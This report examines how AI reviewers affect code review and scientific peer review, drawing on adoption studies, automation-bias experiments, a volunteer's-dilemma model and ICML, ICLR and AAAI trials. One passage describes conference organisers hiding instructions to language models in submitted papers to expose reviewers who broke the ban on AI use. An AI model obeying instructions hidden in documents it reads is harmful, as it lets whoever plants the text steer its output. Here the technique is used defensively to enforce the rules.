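Some projects decided on PRs faster after they adopted AI reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed PRs in 207 open-source projects, from before the projects used AI reviewers to when they used agents. In projects that adopted agents quickly, the average time from opening a PR to a decision fell from 10.4 days per thousand changed lines to 5.9. Projects that adopted AI gradually also sped up, from 8.5 days to 6.0. Those that had relied heavily on earlier language models showed no significant change.

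The researchers found that reviews were faster, but did not find that they were better. They measured quality by counting "review smells", or warning signs in how a review was done, rather than bugs. In the agent period, between 71 and 75 percent of human-only reviews had at least one smell, while the rate for reviews involving agents was mostly above 80 percent. Most of the difference came from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has one AI agent review everything will show that smell even if the agent is excellent. The study is therefore better evidence that faster review brought no visible improvement in quality than that AI made review worse.

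It also offers some evidence of what the human reviewers did. When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspecting in 75 to 95 percent of cases. They posted a summary, and a person answered with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. The reply doesn't show whether the person read the code carefully or read only the summary.

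Developers adopt a much smaller share of suggestions from AI than from people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code changes that agents suggested, compared with 56.5 percent of those that people suggested. But agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted almost the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. They did not adopt the agents' other suggestions, which numbered about 73,000.

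More than half of those comments were either wrong or led the developer to fix the problem in another way. In the second case, the agent had found a real problem. Reading the comments still takes time. Relative to the amount of code under review, agents' comments on human-written code were about seven times as long as people's. Between 85 and 87 percent of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a similar finding, that developers leave about 60 to 70 percent of language models' comments unresolved.

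The agents also left out much of what people use review for. Over 95 percent of their comments were about improving code or finding defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31 percent of their opening comments asked what a change was for or why the author had made it. These questions can expose faults that no single line shows, such as code that correctly solves the wrong problem.

### Why experts let an AI's mistake stand

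In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), the economists Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether experts correct an obvious mistake less readily when they think an AI made it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of its five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The 5 was too harsh for some exercises, which had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI.

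Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

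Both groups gave marks well short of the fair one, and in the harsh case this shared shortfall was several times larger than the effect of the AI label. The teachers seem to have anchored on the 5, whichever source they thought it came from. The experiment can't show how strong the anchoring was, because every teacher saw a mark before giving one. Still, the results suggest that a human colleague's verdict can also mislead a second reviewer, and that an AI's verdict sometimes misleads them more.

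Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to a harsh AI because its strictness made it seem competent, and they estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 percent of the effect. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying what they had just done. The explanation also does not fit well with teachers' rating of the AI as less able overall than a human colleague. Deference was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

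Experts can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both may come from the same shadow on a scan, so they could count the same evidence twice.

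### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who trusts an AI exactly as much as it deserves may find its mistakes harder to spot as they become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. After many images without a target, people come to expect none in the next. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

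This doesn't mean that a more accurate AI lets more faults through overall. The number that get past review is

faults missed = number of items × share with a fault × share of faults that reviewers miss

If Wolfe's figures applied to 1,000 pieces of AI-written work, reviewers would miss 7 percent of the faulty pieces from an AI that made a mistake in half its work, or 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.07 = 35 pieces. They would miss 30 percent of the faulty pieces from an AI that made a mistake in 1 percent of its work, or 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 3 pieces. The better AI is far safer overall, even though reviewers are about four times as likely to miss each of its mistakes.

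The total number of missed faults can still rise if people respond to a better AI by producing much more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), even before counting any low-prevalence effect. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI gets more accurate. The low-prevalence effect matters most when a single missed fault would be a disaster even if the total is low, as when a reviewer has to catch one act of sabotage among thousands of honest changes.

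Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that the miss rate also rose as targets became rarer when researchers pooled several people's judgements of each image. Pooling usually helped, but it made misses more common where individuals missed more than half of the targets. If each of three people independently misses a target 60 percent of the time, a majority of them will miss it about 65 percent of the time.

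How far this applies to code review is uncertain, because reading a program for half an hour is very different from glancing at an image. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance, and a code reviewer can always reread before approving. But later attempts to reduce the effect have often failed. Yu and colleagues recorded growing leniency towards agents' code, which is consistent with the effect but doesn't prove it.

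### When people and AI do better together

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded their changes. They then rated the model's critiques, and training rewarded the kind they rated highly. On other code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example.

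Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments or kept them unchanged, and more rarely added their own, so they mainly filtered its list.

The developers in the 2024 experiment by Tufano and colleagues used ChatGPT's list in much the same way, but it didn't help them find more planted faults. The quality of the list probably explains the difference. ChatGPT's list contained fewer of the planted faults than an unaided developer typically found, whereas CriticGPT caught more bugs than an unaided contractor. When Tufano and colleagues supplied a list of every planted fault, the typical developer reported them all. People who start from an AI's review seem to find about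 as much as the AI does, which helps when the AI is the better reviewer. If so, current AI reviewers should help many people find more bugs, even if those people rarely add any of their own.

The pattern is similar in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews of recent trials in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the benefit varied widely and the trials had a substantial risk of bias. It also describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better in both arrangements than with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

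## Who feels responsible when an AI is one of the reviewers?

People who review code with an AI's help mostly work through its list of faults and add few of their own. They may be short of time, trust the AI too much, or feel that finding faults is no longer their job. Experiments from the 1960s show how easily people in a group come to feel that a task isn't theirs, and later ones suggest that a machine can have the same effect. Developers say they feel they owe an AI reviewer nothing, but some say they feel more responsible for their code when no colleague shares the blame.

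### Leaving it to somebody else

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk to one another over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, but was really a recording. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who thought four others were.

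Darley and Latané attributed the result to diffusion of responsibility rather than indifference, since many of the students who stayed put were visibly upset. The only person to hear a cry for help will carry all the blame for ignoring it, but five listeners share the blame, and each can suppose that somebody else has already gone to help.

Two reviewers of the same pull request are in a similar position, because neither can see whether the other has read the code. But nobody's life is at risk, the reviewers usually know each other, and the record shows who approved the change. The experiment shows why a reviewer might do less, but it didn't measure how often this happens in code review.

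Having others around can also make people work harder. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes evidence for both effects in *Automation*, a report to NASA. People often do simple tasks better in the presence of others, but in a 1989 experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

### Two people and an unreliable aid

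Skitka's experiments used a simple flight simulator. Participants followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched for gauges entering the red. Some had an automated aid that prompted them when they needed to act. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and the wrong instruction for another six. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

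In a comparison of 80 students, those with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. Students who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for following wrong instructions. They answered that question after the task, so some may have been making excuses for errors they had noticed.

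The obvious safeguard is a second person. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all using an unreliable automated aid. In each pair, a "pilot" pressed the buttons while a "co-pilot" helped watch for events and also did multiplication problems.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If one person misses 31 percent of events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10 percent (0.31 × 0.31). The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected an improvement of that size, so the pairs were not working as two independent checks. The multiplication task may have distracted the co-pilots, though real co-pilots have other duties too. Unlike the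 students, whose gauges went back to normal after ten seconds, code reviewers can take their time and reread.

Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Participants who were warned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

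Skitka also gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and an aircraft's gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. She told them how reliable each source was, and they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. This suggests that participants who followed wrong instructions in the simulator more likely failed to look at the gauges than looked at them and decided to overrule them.

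### The volunteer's dilemma

Reviewing takes effort, and a reviewer may reasonably ask whether it is worth it when somebody else might do it instead. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) cites a 2016 simulation of code review that used a similar game, the snowdrift game. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather dig than stay there all night but hopes the other will do it.

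Suppose each of n reviewers can inspect a change, which takes an amount c of time and effort. If anyone catches a fault, every reviewer gains. The average gain, b, is larger than c, even counting the many changes that have no fault. The reviewers decide separately, and each skips the inspection with probability x.

A reviewer who inspects gets b − c. One who skips gets b unless all the others skip too, which is worth b(1 − x^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two choices are worth the same, so nobody gains by changing their habits:

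b − c = b(1 − x^(n−1)), which gives x = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

If each of n reviewers skips the inspection with probability x, the chance that nobody inspects is x^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)), where c is the effort of inspecting and b is the value of catching the fault. If c is a fifth of b, two reviewers both skip 4 percent of the time (0.2²), and five reviewers all skip about 13 percent of the time. A single reviewer always inspects, because there is nobody else to rely on.

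Now add an AI that catches a share q of the faults. A human inspection is useful only for the faults that the AI misses, so the gain from it falls from b to b(1 − q). With two reviewers, the share of faults that get past both the people and the AI is

(1 − q) × (0.2 / (1 − q))² = 0.04 / (1 − q)

This holds until q reaches 0.8. From there on, inspecting has no net benefit, so nobody does it, and everything the AI misses gets through.

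| Faults the AI catches | Chance that each person inspects | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 33% | 13% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 98% | 0% | 2% |

An AI that catches half of the faults therefore doubles the number that get through, and it has to catch more than 96 percent to make the code safer than it was without an AI. The reviewers lose nothing, because until q reaches 0.8 the time they save makes up for the extra faults, and each still gets b − c on average. The loss falls on people who rely on the code without reviewing it, such as the shop's customers.

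This is an illustration, not an estimate, and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that a person who inspects always finds the fault, but the typical developer in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found half. If each person instead finds half, independently of the other, then without an AI both reviewers inspect every change and 25 percent of faults get through. An AI working alone would have to catch more than 75 percent to do better, and the best agent in the recent benchmark of real bugs caught 71.9 percent.

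Another assumption in the model is that the AI doesn't save reviewers time. If an AI that caught half of the faults also halved the time an inspection took, only 2 percent of faults would get through, half as many as with no AI. The evidence on whether AI saves reviewers time is mixed.

Finally, the reviewers in the model care only about costs and gains. Real reviewers may also care about their reputation, their colleagues and doing the job properly.

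### A reviewer that cannot share the blame

Alami, Jensen and Ernst studied why engineers feel accountable for code quality. They interviewed 16 engineers and then ran four focus groups with 23 people. Each group spent an hour reviewing Python code together, then a second hour discussing ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of the participants had written.

The interviewees mostly described accountability for code as a personal matter of pride, integrity, reputation and high standards. When the groups reviewed code together, people began to speak of accountability as shared. One participant said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

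ChatGPT's reviews did not produce this sense of shared duty. One participant would take its suggestions less seriously than a coworker's "simply because you cannot hold the model accountable". Another expected less accountability because "there is no reputation in the game". Participants doubted that ChatGPT understood the context of their code, but many were impressed by its comments, so doubts about its ability can't fully explain the missing sense of duty.

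Another participant said that with an AI reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible". This is the opposite of diffusion of responsibility, and the volunteer's dilemma suggests when to expect it. An AI that joins two human reviewers gives each of them one more reason to leave the work to others, but if it replaces one of them, the remaining reviewer knows that no other person will look. In the model, that reviewer inspects every change as long as the AI catches less than 80 percent of the faults. However, the remaining reviewer may be the code's author, who is likely to overlook the same mistakes when reading the code as when writing it.

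A second study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025), found a similar shift. Twenty engineers submitted code, received reviews from two or three of the others, and then discussed a ChatGPT review of the same code. They described quality as a responsibility shared by the whole team when the reviewers were human, but said it was up to them to check ChatGPT's advice. One said there was "no one to blame but myself when things go wrong". They still felt responsible with ChatGPT, but to their own professional standards rather than to their colleagues.

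Taking people out of review has some benefits. ChatGPT was consistently polite, and engineers did not have to worry about starting an argument with it. One participant pointed out that people who always get harsh comments stop asking for help. But some of the discomfort of human review is useful. Another engineer felt "a bit ashamed" when a colleague's review was much better than theirs, and wanted to do better. An AI's review is less likely to have that effect, because nobody expects to match it.

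These studies recorded what people said about responsibility but did not measure how many faults they found. An engineer can feel responsible for a change and still skim it when tired. The focus group participants were also freelancers hired for the study, with no shared project to protect and no reason to worry about their reputations.

### Authors who have not read their own code

A reviewer's sense of duty also depends on what the author has done. Authors who submit AI-written code without reading it leave the first careful reading to the reviewer, and developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said they now more often met authors who could not explain their changes. In the volunteer's dilemma, this extra work raises c/b, the effort of inspecting relative to its benefit. If c/b doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that both reviewers skip inspection rises from 4 to 16 percent. With an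 AI that catches half of the faults, the share of faults that gets through rises from 8 to 32 percent.

Rahman and colleagues call the extra work "reviewability debt". A PR carries this debt if it looks finished but its author has not explained its purpose, tested it properly or made clear who will maintain it. Their survey, published in October 2026, asked practitioners how an author's effort affected their own, and 128 gave usable answers. Some 57 percent described giving more time and explanation to authors who had visibly put in work. When the author seemed to have done little beyond prompting an AI, 45 percent described something closer to an audit, in which they checked that the code was safe to merge but did not try to teach anyone. Frustration was common, and one respondent felt like "a human debugger to clean up after their bot". About 17 percent said that how the author produced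 the code should make no difference.

The same survey asked whether respondents would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. For simple tidying, 86 percent would probably accept it from a human author and 74 percent from an AI. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 52 percent for a human and 20 percent for an AI. Rahman and colleagues caution that the gap probably overstates the effect of authorship alone, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation.

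These reviewers still seem to feel responsible. Of the 200 who described specific changes to how they review, 62.5 percent said they now check more actively, for example by running the code themselves. But here the AI wrote the code rather than reviewing it, and people may well be warier of AI-written code than of AI reviews. Reviewers may also act differently from how they say they do, since Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written PRs as they gained experience with them.

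A polished PR no longer shows that its author took care, so reviewers look for other signs of care and, in effect, for someone who will answer for the code. When judging AI-written PRs from newcomers, 82 percent of respondents gave a lot of weight to a professional response to their first comments, while only 23 percent gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written code with little thought, 56 percent would review it only after asking the newcomer to show that they understood it.

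### Does it help to put one person in charge?

The volunteer's dilemma has another solution, in which one reviewer always inspects and the other never does. Neither reviewer gains by changing their habits here either, and no fault gets through as long as the AI catches less than 80 percent of faults. The difficulty is agreeing on who inspects, which a team can settle by naming one person for each change. First-aid courses teach people to point at one bystander and tell them to call an ambulance for the same reason.

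Experiments with automated aids support holding people accountable for results. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of participants. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Training, by contrast, did not reduce missed events in the crew experiment. A team that holds its reviewers accountable for speed should not expect the same result as the 2000 study.

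Professional pride may also keep people checking. In the model, a reviewer who gets enough satisfaction from doing the job well will inspect regardless of what the others do, and the dilemma disappears. One of the engineers interviewed by Alami, Jensen and Ernst said that nobody would ask whether the code was clean, but that without care "the project will be a mess" for later developers. This kind of motive can work even when nobody else is checking. But it may depend on having written the code. The engineers connected pride mainly with writing good code, and it faded when they reviewed code together. It is not known whether people take the same pride in code that an AI wrote for them.

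### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person as responsible can also go wrong, because that person may be blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

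One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the control room had misled them.

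Code reviewers could end up in the same position. Dorner and colleagues, who surveyed 100 developers at five companies, point out that people stay formally accountable while tools that cannot bear responsibility do more of the evaluating. One respondent expected to have to review the code "and also the AI review of the code". Several gave legal responsibility as a reason to keep people involved, and one mentioned avoiding lawsuits. A company that keeps a human reviewer mainly for legal protection may care more about having someone's name on the approval than about whether that person had time to read the code.

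In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, a paper about computer decision aids, particularly military ones, Cummings warns that such systems can weaken a user's sense of moral agency. A reviewer who uses one may therefore feel less responsible for a decision and not notice that they will still be blamed for it.

The difference between fair accountability and a crumple zone is whether the person could have prevented the failure. Participants in the flight simulator could check the aid against gauges that were always right, so holding them accountable gave them a reason to check. A reviewer has no such reliable check when they have ten minutes to review 2,000 lines of AI-written code, the author can't explain it, and a manager wants it merged today. Holding that reviewer accountable may make them more anxious when they approve the code, or lead them to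 refuse if they have the authority, but it cannot give them enough time to inspect it properly.

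## What has AI done to scientific peer review?

AI now helps write a large share of reviews at the main machine-learning conferences, often against the rules. Yet when researchers randomly varied whether reviewers could use it, average scores and acceptance rates hardly changed. The evidence on peer review is stronger than that on code review in one respect, because several conferences have run experiments on real submissions. Other fields may differ, though, because machine-learning researchers know language models far better than most scientists do.

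### A trial of two rules

ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. Researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should use language models, so ICML wrote two policies. The conservative policy banned the models, while the permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper, explore related work and polish their wording, but not to judge the paper. For example, a reviewer under the permissive policy could ask a chatbot to explain a concept in a proof, but not to list the paper's weaknesses. Authors could require the ban, and reviewers could say which policy they preferred.

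In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) made two randomised comparisons among people who would accept either policy. For the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban.

| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
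| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

For the second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the two policies, then looked at the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. The two groups' scores for the same paper differed by an average of 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5 percent longer, versus 7 percent in the first comparison.

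Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, also rated the quality of the reviews. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were rated slightly higher in the first comparison, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but no differently in the second. Adjusting for length halved the advantage. Even the remaining advantage may not mean that the reviews were better, because Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with no useful information. Of the ICML reviewers who used a language model and answered a later survey, 76 percent said it had improved their reviews, but the area chairs' ratings give little support for that belief.

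Two committees can accept the same share of papers and still choose different ones, as the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021 showed, so equal averages don't prove that AI had no influence on decisions. No ICML paper got a separate decision under each policy, so the trial can't show whether limited AI help made the choice of papers better, worse or more random.

### When reviewers break the rules

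The survey drew 1,486 responses from reviewers and the chairs who oversee them. Of the reviewers who said they were under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted to using a language model. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one use it did not allow. The prohibited uses included brainstorming criticisms or questions (24.2 percent), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2 percent) and identifying the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8 percent). Reviewers blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One said the model may sometimes have influenced them "to change the final judgment".

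Rule-breaking makes the two groups more alike, which shrinks any difference between their reviews. If AI has the same average effect on everyone who uses it, then

difference in average scores = effect of using AI × (share using AI under the permissive policy − share using AI under the ban)

The trial could easily have missed an effect of AI use on scores, because many reviewers under the ban seem to have used AI anyway. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran some of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classed about 65 percent of the reviews from the permissive group as at least partly AI-written, and about 52 percent of those from the group under the ban. If those figures are right, the policy changed the behaviour of only 13 reviewers in 100. Even if using AI raised a reviewer's score by half a point, the two groups' average scores would then differ by only 0.5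 × 0.13 = 0.065 points, which is within the trial's uncertainty range of −0.067 to 0.071.

The survey suggests a much bigger gap in AI use, with 91.5 percent of reviewers using it under the permissive policy and 22.5 percent under the ban. With a gap that size, if using AI changed a review's score by half a point, the average scores of the two groups would have differed by about 0.35 points, which the trial would almost certainly have detected. But the survey probably overstates the gap, because it included people who had chosen their policy based on how they felt about AI, and some who broke the ban may not have admitted it. The detector may understate the gap, because it can't identify someone who used AI to understand a paper and then wrote the review alone. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on scores only if the true gap is closer to the survey's figures.

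Any effect in the first comparison would have shrunk further, because papers under the permissive policy could also get reviewers who were under the ban. The conference's totals imply that these reviewers wrote more than a third of the reviews of those papers.

Still, both the survey and the detector showed less AI use under the ban, and Kim, Deng and colleagues argue that rule-breaking alone can't explain the lack of an effect. The result is decent evidence that a conference can permit limited AI help without shifting its average scores. It is much weaker evidence about reviews written entirely by AI, which neither policy allowed.

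The area chairs had no specific guidance on AI, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used it. Nearly half of those who described how they used it had asked it to combine the reviewers' views. An area chair may therefore recommend a decision after reading an AI's summary of reviews that AI helped to write.

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that should show more clearly how reviewers use AI. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work unaided, to use a language model with little guidance, or to use one with more structured guidance. The model is built into the reviewing website, which records every exchange, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had. A reviewer assigned to work unaided could still use another chatbot, which these records would not capture. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results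 yet.

### How many reviews does AI write?

The best-known estimate is for ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that, according to Pangram, AI had fully written about 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews submitted for the 2026 conference, and more than half showed some sign of AI use.

A detector can mistakenly flag text that a person wrote unaided. To measure how often this happens, Pangram ran its detector on conference reviews from 2022, before AI-written reviews were common. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that there were over 10,000 of these reviews. The detector classed none of them as fully AI-written and 12 as AI-edited. Since it wrongly classed none of the 10,000 as fully AI-written, the true rate of that error is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would mean at most about 23 false alarms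 among ICLR's 75,800 reviews. The detector flagged about 16,000, so false alarms can't explain the estimate.

Pangram could also class a review as AI-written when a chatbot only polished it, and this mistake is harder to rule out. Suppose a reviewer reads a paper closely, writes down six criticisms in rough English and has a chatbot turn them into polished paragraphs. The judgement is still the reviewer's, even though the AI chose the wording. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed such reviews as AI-written. The reviews from 2022 don't show how often Pangram makes this mistake, because hardly anyone was polishing reviews with chatbots then. The 21 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how often AI worded the reviews than of how often it judged the papers.

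The figure also doesn't show how many reviewers broke the rules, because ICLR allowed them to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, and the detector can't tell whether a reviewer met those conditions. The organisers decided to use detectors only to pick out reviews for a closer look. They threatened penalties for very poor reviews, such as those with false claims or invented references, and the penalties could include rejecting the reviewer's own papers.

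ICML's organisers got stronger proof by hiding instructions to language models in the papers and checking whether reviews showed signs that a model had followed them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000.

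The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in return for having their own work reviewed. An earlier version of the announcement linked those papers to all 506 reviewers, but the organisers corrected it on 26 March. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong presumably lost their chance at publication too. Some of the rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews.

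The method mostly caught people who gave a paper to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review. It flagged about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban. In the survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers admitted to using AI, even though the people the organisers had caught were left out. The detector estimated that around half of reviews contained AI text. These figures measure different things, but they show that a conference can find strong proof against a few careless reviewers and still have little idea how many others broke the rule.

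### Feedback on a finished review

ICLR had tried a more modest use of AI the year before. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that read each review alongside the paper and sent the reviewer private suggestions. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model made by Meta. After the tool flagged that the paper seemed to give results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The tool did not suggest new criticisms and had no access to the reviewer's scores.

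The researchers randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other chosen reviews needed none. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. The feedback therefore led about one in six recipients to revise a review they would otherwise have left unchanged. Reviewers adopted about 18 percent of all the suggestions, close to the share of AI agents' suggestions that developers adopted in Zhong and colleagues' study.

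Two machine-learning researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time and found it clearer and more informative. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result doesn't measure the tool's effect on the average review. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and people tend to rate longer reviews more highly.

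The feedback made authors' replies 6 percent longer and reviewers' answers to those replies 5.5 percent longer. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers for which the researchers had chosen at least one review for feedback and 30.8 percent of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 reviewers who had received this feedback and interviewed nine of them. More than half of the 51 had revised their reviews, about twice the rate at the conference, so the sample probably overrepresents people who engaged with the tool. Even in this sample, most of the changes reviewers described added explanation or made the wording clearer. One reported, "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Another said the tool wasn't very useful but had helped stretch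 a review from about 200 words to 250.

The reviewers mostly wanted help with harder work, such as finding earlier research that a paper had overlooked. Some resented getting criticism after they had finished. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they were confident in their reviews or because those reviews needed less work. On average, the respondents did not feel that the tool made them less accountable for their reviews, which makes sense because they had already reached their own judgement when the feedback arrived.

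### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and had an AI review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for the 2026 conference received one review labelled as AI-generated. Producing the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with a donation. Each AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews and did not replace any human reviewer. It listed strengths and weaknesses but did not score the paper or recommend a decision.

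Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. They rated AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Fifty-four percent found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI was poor at judging how new or important a paper was.

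The committee members saw people and AI as having different strengths. Forty-seven percent agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, while 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their own view of the paper. This could mean they were not swayed by the AI's opinion, or that they skimmed its review because it was too long. The figure may also be unreliable, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

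The survey is good evidence that many participants in the pilot welcomed the AI reviews. It can't show that those reviews were more accurate, because respondents gave impressions that nobody checked against known errors. Respondents were also volunteers, and most ratings of human reviews came from authors, while most ratings of AI reviews came from committee members. Authors had a reason to prefer the AI, since the human reviews came with scores that could get their papers rejected. Because every paper got an AI review, the pilot had no comparison group to show whether it changed the conference's decisions.

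### How good are AI reviewers at science?

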